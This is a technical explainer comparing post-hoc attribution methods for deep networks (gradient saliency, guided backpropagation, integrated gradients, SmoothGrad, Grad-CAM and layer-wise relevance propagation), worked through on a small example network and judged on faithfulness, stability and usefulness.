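# Post-hoc explanation methods for deep learning: relevance propagation, saliency and perturbation methods compared

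## What a post-hoc explanation is, and the three criteria for judging it

Post-hoc explanation methods estimate how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a trained neural network. For example, they can score every pixel in a photograph that the network classifies as a dog, or every word in a film review. Deep networks compute their outputs through millions or billions of multiplications and additions. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect these operations, but doing so does not reveal why the network classified the photograph as a dog. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods to explain such outputs. The main ones are gradient saliency, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and perturbation methods, and they often give different scores for the same output. Researchers compare them on three criteria: whether the scores reflect what the network does (faithfulness),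 whether they stay consistent (stability), and whether they help people do anything better (human usefulness).

### How a network turns an input into scores

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In many networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which passes positive signals and blocks negative ones. A neuron k that receives signals aⱼ from the layer below therefore has the output

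aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ),

where wⱼₖ is the weight on the connection from neuron j and bₖ is the bias. In a classifier, the last layer leaves out the ReLU and produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and a further formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the predictions match the labels on a large set of examples. After that the weights stay fixed, and the network is simply a function f from inputs to scores.

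Many explanation methods rely on the gradient of this function with respect to its input. This gradient lists, for each input number, the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear function f = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the gradient is (w1, w2) at every input. In a ReLU network, it varies from input to input because it depends on which neurons are active. The backpropagation algorithm computes all the entries in one pass from the output back to the input, applying the chain rule layer by layer. Training uses the same algorithm to find the gradient with respect to the weights.

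A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), f = h1 − 2·h2.

At the input x = (2, 1), the first neuron gives h1 = ReLU(3) = 3 and the second gives h2 = ReLU(1) = 1, so f = 3 − 2·1 = 1. This network and input are the common test case for the methods below.

Even here it is not obvious how much of the output to attribute to x1. Raising x1 raises h1, which increases the output, but it also raises h2, which decreases the output with twice the weight. The answer also depends on the input values. At x = (1, 2), the sum reaching h2 is −1, so the ReLU sets h2 to 0 and f is 3. For an image classifier that takes in 224 by 224 pixels, the same problem arises at 50,176 positions.

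### Post-hoc, local, attribution

A post-hoc explanation is produced after a model has been trained and does not change the model. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes the approach as taking any model, typically the best performing one, and analysing it in a second step. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a sum in which each term depends on only a few inputs. However, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that a model's readability is itself a claim that needs testing. Its example is attention weights, the numbers some language models use to weight the words of a text. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until experiments in 2019 cast doubt on that.

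A local explanation concerns one output for one input. Global explanations try to characterise the whole model, for instance by searching for the input that maximises a class score. Such a prototype can show the network's ideal example of a dog, but it is little help in explaining which features of a borderline photograph counted for and against that class.

An attribution is a local explanation that gives each input feature a score. Samek and colleagues illustrate it with a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For one mixture with a low predicted strength, the attribution gave negative scores to the low cement content and the young age of the sample, and a positive score to the large amount of blast furnace slag, which partly offset the negative scores. When the features are pixels, the scores form a second image, which can be drawn in colour over the original as a heatmap.

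A list of this kind shows where the important features are, but not how the network used them. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people had to tell curves with a small peak from curves with a small valley. A fully correct heatmap marked the part of the curve that mattered, but people still had to look at the curve to see whether it was a peak or a valley. Some other methods try to fill this gap by explaining outputs through concepts such as colour, material or object part.

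An attribution also does not show where the network's behaviour came from or how the network carries it out. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish three things an output can be traced to: the input features, the training examples, and internal components such as neurons. They point out that the feature scores for a prediction may show no reliance on a sensitive attribute even though a set of neurons encodes a biased pattern. A score for one input also does not carry over to the next input, or to the world outside the model. A high score for cement means that the network's prediction responds to cement, but it does not show whether adding cement would make the concrete stronger.

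### Three questions about the same output

The main families of methods start from different questions, and much of their disagreement comes from there.

Gradient methods measure how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in the input. Sensitivity is different from contribution. If a network classifies an image as a dog with very high confidence, a slight change to any pixel may barely move the score, even though the dog's pixels are the whole reason for it.

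Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output score among its inputs. It splits the score among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then splits each neuron's share in the same way until it reaches the input. Samek and colleagues compare this to current in an electrical circuit, where whatever flows into a junction flows out.

Perturbation methods measure how a network's output changes when part of the input is removed. The simplest version covers a patch of the image with grey, runs the network again and records how far the score falls. A network needs a value for every input, so the missing part must be replaced with something, and the choice of grey, blur or noise affects the result. Perturbation methods also apply to graph neural networks, which process sets of linked items, and the links can be removed too.

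Two explanations of the same output can differ without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. If we measure contributions from the reference input (0, 0), neither feature has any effect without the other, and two standard methods split the credit equally, (1/2, 1/2). If we start from (1, 0), only x2 changes, and one of those methods, which follows the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, gives x2 all the credit, (0, 1). Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap means little until one knows which assumptions produced it. But explanations can also differ because a method gives scores that don't correspond to any sensible question about the network.

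### Faithfulness, and why it is not plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does with the input. It matters wherever someone treats the explanation as evidence. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) mention a clinician who checks whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant signs, and a developer who looks for the cause of an error and may fix the wrong thing if the explanation is unfaithful. Faithfulness also matters legally in the United States, where a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Some have proposed using explanation methods to write these notices when the decision was made by a neural network or other opaque model. If the explanation is unfaithful, the notice gives the applicant the wrong reasons.

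Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what people expect. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that confusing it with faithfulness is dangerous. They imagined a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made that prediction. An explanation that looked absurd would at least make the judge suspicious.

A heatmap can look right while misrepresenting how a model classifies an image. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier on the images. When they tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, it still chose the matching class 97 percent of the time. A heatmap that highlighted a bird's beak and wings but not the sky would reassure most viewers, yet it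 would be badly unfaithful because it would hide the background that is enough to determine the classification. A faithful heatmap would highlight the sky and look like an error, which could alert a developer to the fault in the training data.

Visual appeal is also a poor guide because a picture of edges easily passes for an explanation. People expect the evidence to be where an object's outline is. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the heatmaps of some saliency methods strikingly resemble the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that marks outlines and uses no trained model. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the heatmaps of guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, look more appealing than those of the plain gradient but are not better in any clear sense.

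Jacovi and Goldberg held that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether the explanation was right would already understand the model and would not need it. They also objected to treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers disagree about how to measure this, and the accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

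### Stability

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or when someone runs the method again. Among the properties researchers have proposed, Sarpong and Commey list a strict mathematical version for input changes. It requires a constant L such that ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′, where φ(x) is the list of scores at x. The explanation can then change by at most L times as much as the input. Repeated runs can give different explanations when a method draws random samples, as some widely used perturbation methods do. A radiologist interviewed for *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) worried about heatmaps that mark slightly different parts of an X-ray each time, since a small area can decide the diagnosis. A model developer in the same study welcomed the variation as a way to find several sets of features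 that are each enough for the prediction.

High stability does not make an explanation good, since a method that returned the same scores for every input would satisfy the inequality with L = 0 but explain nothing. A faithful explanation must sometimes change abruptly because the model does. In the example network, h2 switches on when x1 rises above x2, and the output then follows a different formula. Instability is a warning sign mainly when the scores jump without a matching change in the network's behaviour.

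### Human usefulness

Human usefulness is how much an explanation improves what people do, such as predicting the model's outputs, finding its errors or deciding when to overrule it. Measuring it requires comparing people's performance on the same task with and without the explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whatever their quality, so satisfaction is weak evidence that a method is useful.

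An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg devised a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw punctuation highlighted, and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. A faithful explanation can also fail to help some of its users. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict the classifications of a simulated AI from curves and heatmaps. With fully correct heatmaps, participants got 69 percent right on average, where guessing would give 50, and some stayed near chance. With heatmaps that overlapped the true region by only 55 percent, the average fell to 52.5 percent, so the accuracy of the explanation clearly helped in this task.

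### The missing answer key

Testing a classifier is simple because each test photograph comes with a label, but explanations usually have no label to check against. Samek and colleagues observe that to write down the correct explanation, an expert would already have to understand how the network decides. Without a known correct explanation, nobody can fully check the test used to grade explanations either, a problem that Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call the Challenge of Unverifiability in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. In one of their experiments, the plain gradient ranked first of three methods on one measure of faithfulness and last on another.

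*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) attributes the problem to our inability to observe a model's decision process directly, which leaves only proxies with differing assumptions. That is true of large networks in practice, but observation alone would not solve the problem. We can see every step of the example network, yet turning h1 − 2·h2 into separate scores for x1 and x2 still requires a further choice, such as a reference input or a rule for dividing credit.

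Without known correct explanations to compare against, researchers have collected several other kinds of evidence. Proofs establish how a method must behave on a whole class of networks. In randomisation experiments, researchers scramble the network's weights and check that the explanation changes, as any explanation of what the weights do should. In removal tests, they delete the features with the highest scores and observe the output, although the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. In stability tests, they compare one explanation with another, and in studies with people, they measure performance on a task.

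Another option is to build an artificial problem in which the answer is known. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of answer, the features that determine the label in the data and the features that the trained model uses. For the birds and dogs, these are the animals and the backgrounds, and an explanation of the model should point to the backgrounds. The researchers could treat the background as the known answer because they had tested the classifier on empty sky and bamboo. That test shows that the background is enough for the classification, but it doesn't show that the animals contributed nothing.

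## Gradient saliency and guided backpropagation

The most direct gradient method draws the gradient of a class score as an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They began with a linear model, where the class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values and the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its class score S:

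S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

One backward pass gives the gradient w. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so Simonyan and his co-authors took the absolute value of each entry in w and kept the largest of the three for each pixel. The resulting gradient map has one non-negative number per pixel.

In the example network at (2, 1), both neurons are active, so near this input f = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 − x2) = −x1 + 3·x2. The gradient is (−1, 3). The saliency map drops the sign, so it shows (1, 3).

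Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give a practical reason for dropping the sign in *SmoothGrad*. A dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a bright ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are evidence of a ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, but that the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset. Even for the digits, a positive gradient only means that brightening the pixel would raise the score.

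Gradient saliency maps carry some information about where objects are. Simonyan and his colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest. Their network was trained only on class labels, and they missed on 46.4 percent of the test images. The winning entry, which was trained on boxes, missed on 29.9 percent. But a map can locate an object without showing what the network used to classify it.

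### Sensitivity and contribution

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar earns far more in the second investment. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first. The gradient therefore shows where to invest the next dollar, but not how much each investment contributed to the total.

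The same gap can appear in images. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports that most of the high-gradient pixels in a photograph of a camera lay outside the camera. This remained true after the researchers blackened parts of the picture to the left of the camera and above it. This is only one photograph, but the result is what we would expect if a network's score can be sensitive to changes in regions that hold no evidence for the class.

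### Three rules for passing a signal back through a ReLU

Backpropagation sends a signal from the output down through the layers, multiplying it by the weights on the way. Two other methods do almost the same and differ only in how they treat a ReLU. Let y be the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it from above on the way back. Each method either passes R on or replaces it with zero:

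| Method | Passes R when | Scores at (2, 1) | Scores at (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | y > 0 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Deconvolutional network | R > 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and R > 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

At (2, 1), a signal of 1 leaves the output and reaches h1 as 1 and h2 as −2. Both neurons are active, so the gradient rule passes both signals. The inputs receive (1, 1) through h1 and (−2, 2) through h2, which add up to (−1, 3). The other two rules set the −2 at h2 to zero, which leaves (1, 1). They therefore give x1 a positive score, although raising x1 lowers the output.

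At (1, −2), h1 is inactive, h2 is 3 and the output is −6. The gradient rule blocks h1 and leaves (−2, 2) from h2. The deconvolutional network does not use the forward pass and gives (1, 1) again, as it would for any input to this network. Guided backpropagation blocks h1 because it is inactive and h2 because its signal is negative, so both input scores are zero.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a deconvolutional network to see which pattern in an image had activated a neuron deep inside a convolutional network, not to explain classifications. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map. Zeiler and Fergus kept one activation, set the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. They removed negative signals so that the reconstructions,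 like feature maps after a ReLU, would never be negative. In one case, the image patches that most strongly activated a feature map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

The deconvolutional network depends on max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of a feature map. Its reverse pass uses the recorded positions of those maxima to put the signal back in the right places. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a network without max-pooling and found that the deconvolutional network produced no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. They introduced guided backpropagation to fix this. It passes the signal back through a ReLU only where both the forward input and the backward signal are positive. The forward condition ties the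 picture to the particular image, and the backward condition removes the influence of neurons that lower the activation being visualised. The new pictures were much sharper, with or without max-pooling, though the researchers judged this by eye. They also noted that the result is not a true gradient.

Cutting negative signals makes sense when showing what excites a neuron, but it is harder to defend when explaining a classification, where evidence against a class also matters. Suppose the example network had a second class with the score g = 2·h1 − h2. At (2, 1) its gradient is (1, 3), so x1 affects this score in the opposite direction from the first class's score. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 2), which looks identical to the first class's (1, 1) once both are scaled for display.

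Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, saw something similar in VGG-16, an image classifier. They gave it a picture of a tabby cat and computed maps for the winning class and several random classes. The gradient map changed greatly from class to class, while the maps from the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation hardly changed. They argue that guided backpropagation mostly reconstructs the input image, and support this with a proof for networks with random weights.

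### Gradient × input

A simple way to turn sensitivities into contributions is to multiply each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value. In the investment example, this gives $105,000 and $10,000, which are the exact contributions. In the example network, it gives (2·(−1), 1·3) = (−2, 3), which adds up to the output of 1.

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the input goes to zero. This holds for x2, and setting x2 to zero lowers the output by 3, from 1 to −2. But setting x1 to zero switches h2 off along the way, which changes the gradient. The output stays at 1, so the actual effect is 0, not −2. On ReLU networks, gradient × input also coincides with one of the LRP rules.

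Multiplying the gradient by the input produces maps that look sharper than plain gradient maps, but Smilkov and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. A pixel with the value zero also always gets a score of zero, so if black is encoded as zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network relies on the ball.

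A more serious fault appears where the network's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient × input assigns x zero attribution, even though x alone caused the output to rise.

Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In one sequence they plotted, gradient × input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input, found both patterns.

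### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to average the gradient over the whole way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, instead of reading it only at the end. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, along a straight line. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with the reference 0 and the input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

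This is an instance of completeness, the property that the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). People can therefore treat the scores as shares of that difference. For example, Sundararajan and his co-authors studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They reported that, for one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 percent of the score and all other pairs −3 percent. Plain gradients do not generally add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they cannot be treated as shares.

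On the example network with the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (−2, 3), the same as gradient × input. The points on the line from the reference to the input have the form (2α, α). At all of them except the reference itself, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive, so both neurons are active and the gradient is (−1, 3). The average gradient along the line therefore equals the gradient at the input.

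*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves that gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline for a class of networks that includes ReLU networks without biases. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every activation by α. No neuron switches on or off, so f(αx) = α·f(x) and the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. The exact integral therefore takes only one backward pass. The argument fails for networks with biases because a neuron can switch partway along the line, as happens at x = 1 in 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

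The two methods also differ when the reference is not zero. Suppose the reference for the example network is (1, 2), where f is 3. On the first half of the line to the input (2, 1), h2 is inactive and the gradient is (1, 1). On the second half, the gradient is (−1, 3). The average is (0, 2), and multiplying it by the input differences, 1 and −1, gives scores of (0, −2), which add up to 1 − 3. The score of x2 changes from 3 to −2 although the network and the input are the same. Both scores are correct for their reference, because x2 is higher than 0, which raises the output, and lower than 2, which reduces it.

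Researchers therefore need to justify their choice of reference. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a sequence of all-zero word vectors, which does not correspond to any real text. A black reference also recreates the problem with the black ball, because a pixel that equals its reference value always gets an attribution score of zero. Sarpong and Commey list other options, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image, and ask researchers to report which one they used.

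The straight line is also a choice, since any path from the reference to the input that never turns back in any feature gives scores that satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and his co-authors defended the straight line on grounds of symmetry, arguing that it is the only single path guaranteed to give the same score to two features that play the same role in the function and have the same values. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced those claims with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods, but neither these axioms nor the symmetry argument determines which reference to use.

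In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and his co-authors found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so if they don't roughly do so, the program needs more points. This check does not detect a poor choice of reference.

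### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the image. SmoothGrad averages the noise away. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂f/∂x at x + noise.

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of about 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps when they averaged over more than 50 noisy copies. On the example network, small noise changes nothing because the gradient is constant around (2, 1). With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 8 percent of the copies fall where h2 is inactive, and the average gradient over many copies is about (−0.84, 2.84).

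SmoothGrad is based on the assumption that the gradient's rapid fluctuations are meaningless. To support this, Smilkov and his co-authors followed one pixel's gradient between two images that look identical to a person and found that it changed considerably. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might instead accurately reflect what the network does. If so, smoothing would hide that behavior, and a cleaner map is not evidence for either interpretation. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of the noisy copies of the image have pixel values outside the valid range, which adds more noise to the map.

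### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last one, and never reaches the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in every feature map Aₖ of that layer. The average over the positions of a feature map becomes its weight wₖ, and the heatmap is

ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ).

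The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class. In VGG-16 the result is a 14 by 14 grid, and each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels when the grid is enlarged to the size of the input image.

Grad-CAM assumes that neurons in the last convolutional layer respond to meaningful features, such as object parts, and preserve information about their location. When Selvaraju and his co-authors used earlier layers of another network, the maps were much worse at distinguishing classes. Grad-CAM also assumes that a single average weight can represent a feature map's influence everywhere in the image.

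The example network has no grid, but we can treat h1 and h2 as feature maps with one position each. The weights are 1 and −2, so the heatmap is the single number ReLU(1·3 − 2·1) = 1, which does not show how much x1 and x2 each contributed.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat when the target class was cat and the dog when it was dog, whereas guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for both classes. Guided Grad-CAM recovers fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. For the tiger cat class, it shows the cat's stripes but not the dog beside it. Because guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class, the choice of animal comes almost entirely from the coarse Grad-CAM map. The stripes appear because they are in the picture, so seeing them in the map does not show that the network used them.

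### Sign, size, class and resolution

The same red patch on a heatmap can therefore mean different things, depending on the method:

| Method | Scores at (2, 1) | Sign | Size | Depends on the class | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (1, 3) | Dropped | Rate of change | Yes | Pixel |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | Unreliable | No defined unit | Weakly | Pixel |
| Gradient × input | (−2, 3) | For or against, compared with zero | Estimated contribution | Yes | Pixel |
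| Integrated gradients, zero reference | (−2, 3) | For or against, compared with the reference | Share of f(x) − f(x′) | Yes | Pixel |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | (−0.84, 2.84) | Kept unless the user drops it | Average rate of change | Yes | Pixel |
| Grad-CAM | 1 for the whole input | Positive only | Relative within one map | Yes | Cell of the chosen layer |

The sign of a pixel's attribution may be wrong. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from images given to Inception V3, a large image classifier, gradient × input and integrated gradients were poor at predicting whether the score would rise or fall.

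Heatmaps often don't preserve the size of the attribution scores. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, and without a correction the map can come out almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile before assigning colours. Anyone who wants to use completeness, for example to say that one region accounts for half the model's score, has to work from the original values.

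## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) to measure how much each pixel contributed for or against a classification. They argued that the gradient does not measure this, since the slope of a function at a point has no direct relationship to its value there.

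### Conservation

Bach and colleagues defined LRP as any procedure that satisfies a set of constraints. LRP gives the output neuron a relevance of f(x), then divides all of each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from above. The total is therefore the same in every layer, and the input scores add up to f(x). LRP papers call this property conservation, which is the same as completeness.

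Conservation does not determine how large each share should be. Bach and colleagues showed this with a decomposition that conserves relevance but means very little, in which each term in a sum receives a share proportional to its absolute size. In the example network, the output neuron adds 3 from h1 and −2 from h2, so h1 would receive 3/5 of the output and h2 would receive 2/5. The shares add up to 1, but h2 has a positive score even though it lowers the output. Under this formula, every score has the same sign as the output, so no part of an image could count against the predicted class.

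### The main rules

Let zⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ be the contribution of neuron j to neuron k in the layer above, and let zₖ = Σⱼ zⱼₖ + bₖ be the total that reaches neuron k, including its bias. The basic rule shares out relevance in proportion to the contributions, with their signs:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ.

In the example network with input (2, 1), the output neuron has relevance 1 and receives 3 from h1 and −2 from h2, which add up to 1. The basic rule therefore gives h1 a relevance of 3 and h2 a relevance of −2. The inputs x1 and x2 contribute 2 and 1 to h1, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1. They contribute 2 and −1 to h2, which add up to 1, so its relevance of −2 splits into −4 and 2. The total relevance is 2 − 4 = −2 for x1 and 1 + 2 = 3 for x2.

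A neuron's bias also receives a share of its relevance. If the inputs contribute 2 to a neuron and the bias contributes 1, a third of the neuron's relevance goes to the bias instead of the inputs. Conservation then holds only if we count the bias as an extra input or spread its share over the real ones.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A neuron that receives 100 and −99.9 has a total of 0.1, so the rule multiplies its relevance by 1,000 for one input and by −999 for the other. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

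Rⱼ = Σₖ zⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ.

The small constant ε absorbs some relevance, especially where the contributions cancel. With ε = 0.5, the scores in the example network shrink to about (−0.63, 1.46) and add up to 0.83.

Bach and colleagues also proposed the alpha-beta rule, which keeps the denominators away from cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (α·z⁺ⱼₖ / z⁺ₖ + β·z⁻ⱼₖ / z⁻ₖ) · Rₖ, with α + β = 1.

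Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts, and the constants α and β let the user weight the evidence for and against. Both fractions are positive, so β must be negative for counter-evidence to get the opposite sign. With α = 2 and β = −1, h1 receives 2 and h2 receives −1. With α = β = 1/2, each receives 1/2, which is the same fault as in the counterexample.

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions. In the example network, h1 then receives the whole output and h2 receives nothing. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to h1, so the final scores are (2/3, 1/3).

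The gamma rule is a compromise that keeps negative contributions but increases the positive weights:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γw⁺ᵢₖ) · Rₖ.

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive-only rule. In the example network, x1's score becomes positive once γ rises above 0.5 and exceeds x2's once γ passes about 1.85.

| Rule | Scores at (2, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|
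| Basic | (−2, 3) | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | (−0.63, 1.46) | 0.83 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 |
| Positive-only (α = 1, β = 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | 1 |

The basic and positive-only rules both conserve relevance, but they rank the two inputs in opposite order. The basic rule's ranking fits the network's behaviour better here, because setting x2 to zero lowers the output and setting x1 to zero does not. The positive-only scores reflect only how much each input raised h1, the one neuron that raised the output.

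Sarpong and Commey add that some rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. For instance, if the example network's output were h1 + h2, it would be 4 at (2, 1) and would stay at 4 for any x2 between −2 and 2. The basic rule gives (4, 0), which correctly assigns no relevance to x2. The positive-only rule gives (3, 1), because it counts x2's positive contribution to h1 and ignores its equal negative contribution to h2. In deep networks, the positive-only rule's scores also converge to a pattern that hardly depends on the upper layers.

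### Different rules at different depths

People rarely use one rule for a whole network. A common combination for image classifiers uses the basic rule near the output, the epsilon rule in the middle and the gamma rule near the pixels. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations have produced more faithful maps in experiments than any single rule. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that researchers should justify.

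The choice of rule can greatly affect faithfulness. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, measured the faithfulness of several methods on a vision transformer by removing image patches in order of relevance. Changing one LRP variant from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06. They saw less noise in language models than in vision transformers and kept the epsilon rule for language models. They list the need to adjust γ for vision transformers as a limitation. The best γ can vary widely even within one network. For a similar vision transformer, Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, set γ to 130 in the convolution that reads the pixels and to 0.001 in the linear layers.

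### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives exactly the same scores as gradient × input. The proof works down from the output. There the relevance is f, which equals f times its derivative with respect to itself, 1. Now suppose that every neuron k in some layer has the relevance aₖ·gₖ, where gₖ = ∂f/∂aₖ. The basic rule then gives a neuron j in the layer below

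Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · aₖgₖ.

If neuron k is active, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so aₖ = zₖ and the two cancel. An inactive neuron passes back neither relevance nor gradient. This leaves aⱼ times the sum of wⱼₖgₖ over the active neurons, and by the chain rule that sum is ∂f/∂aⱼ. The relation therefore also holds one layer down, and the same argument extends it layer by layer to the inputs.

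When the denominators include biases, the same cancellation works, but the scores no longer add up to f. The basic rule therefore fails on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) in the same way as gradient × input. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive, so the rule assigns the whole output to the output bias of 1 and gives x a score of zero.

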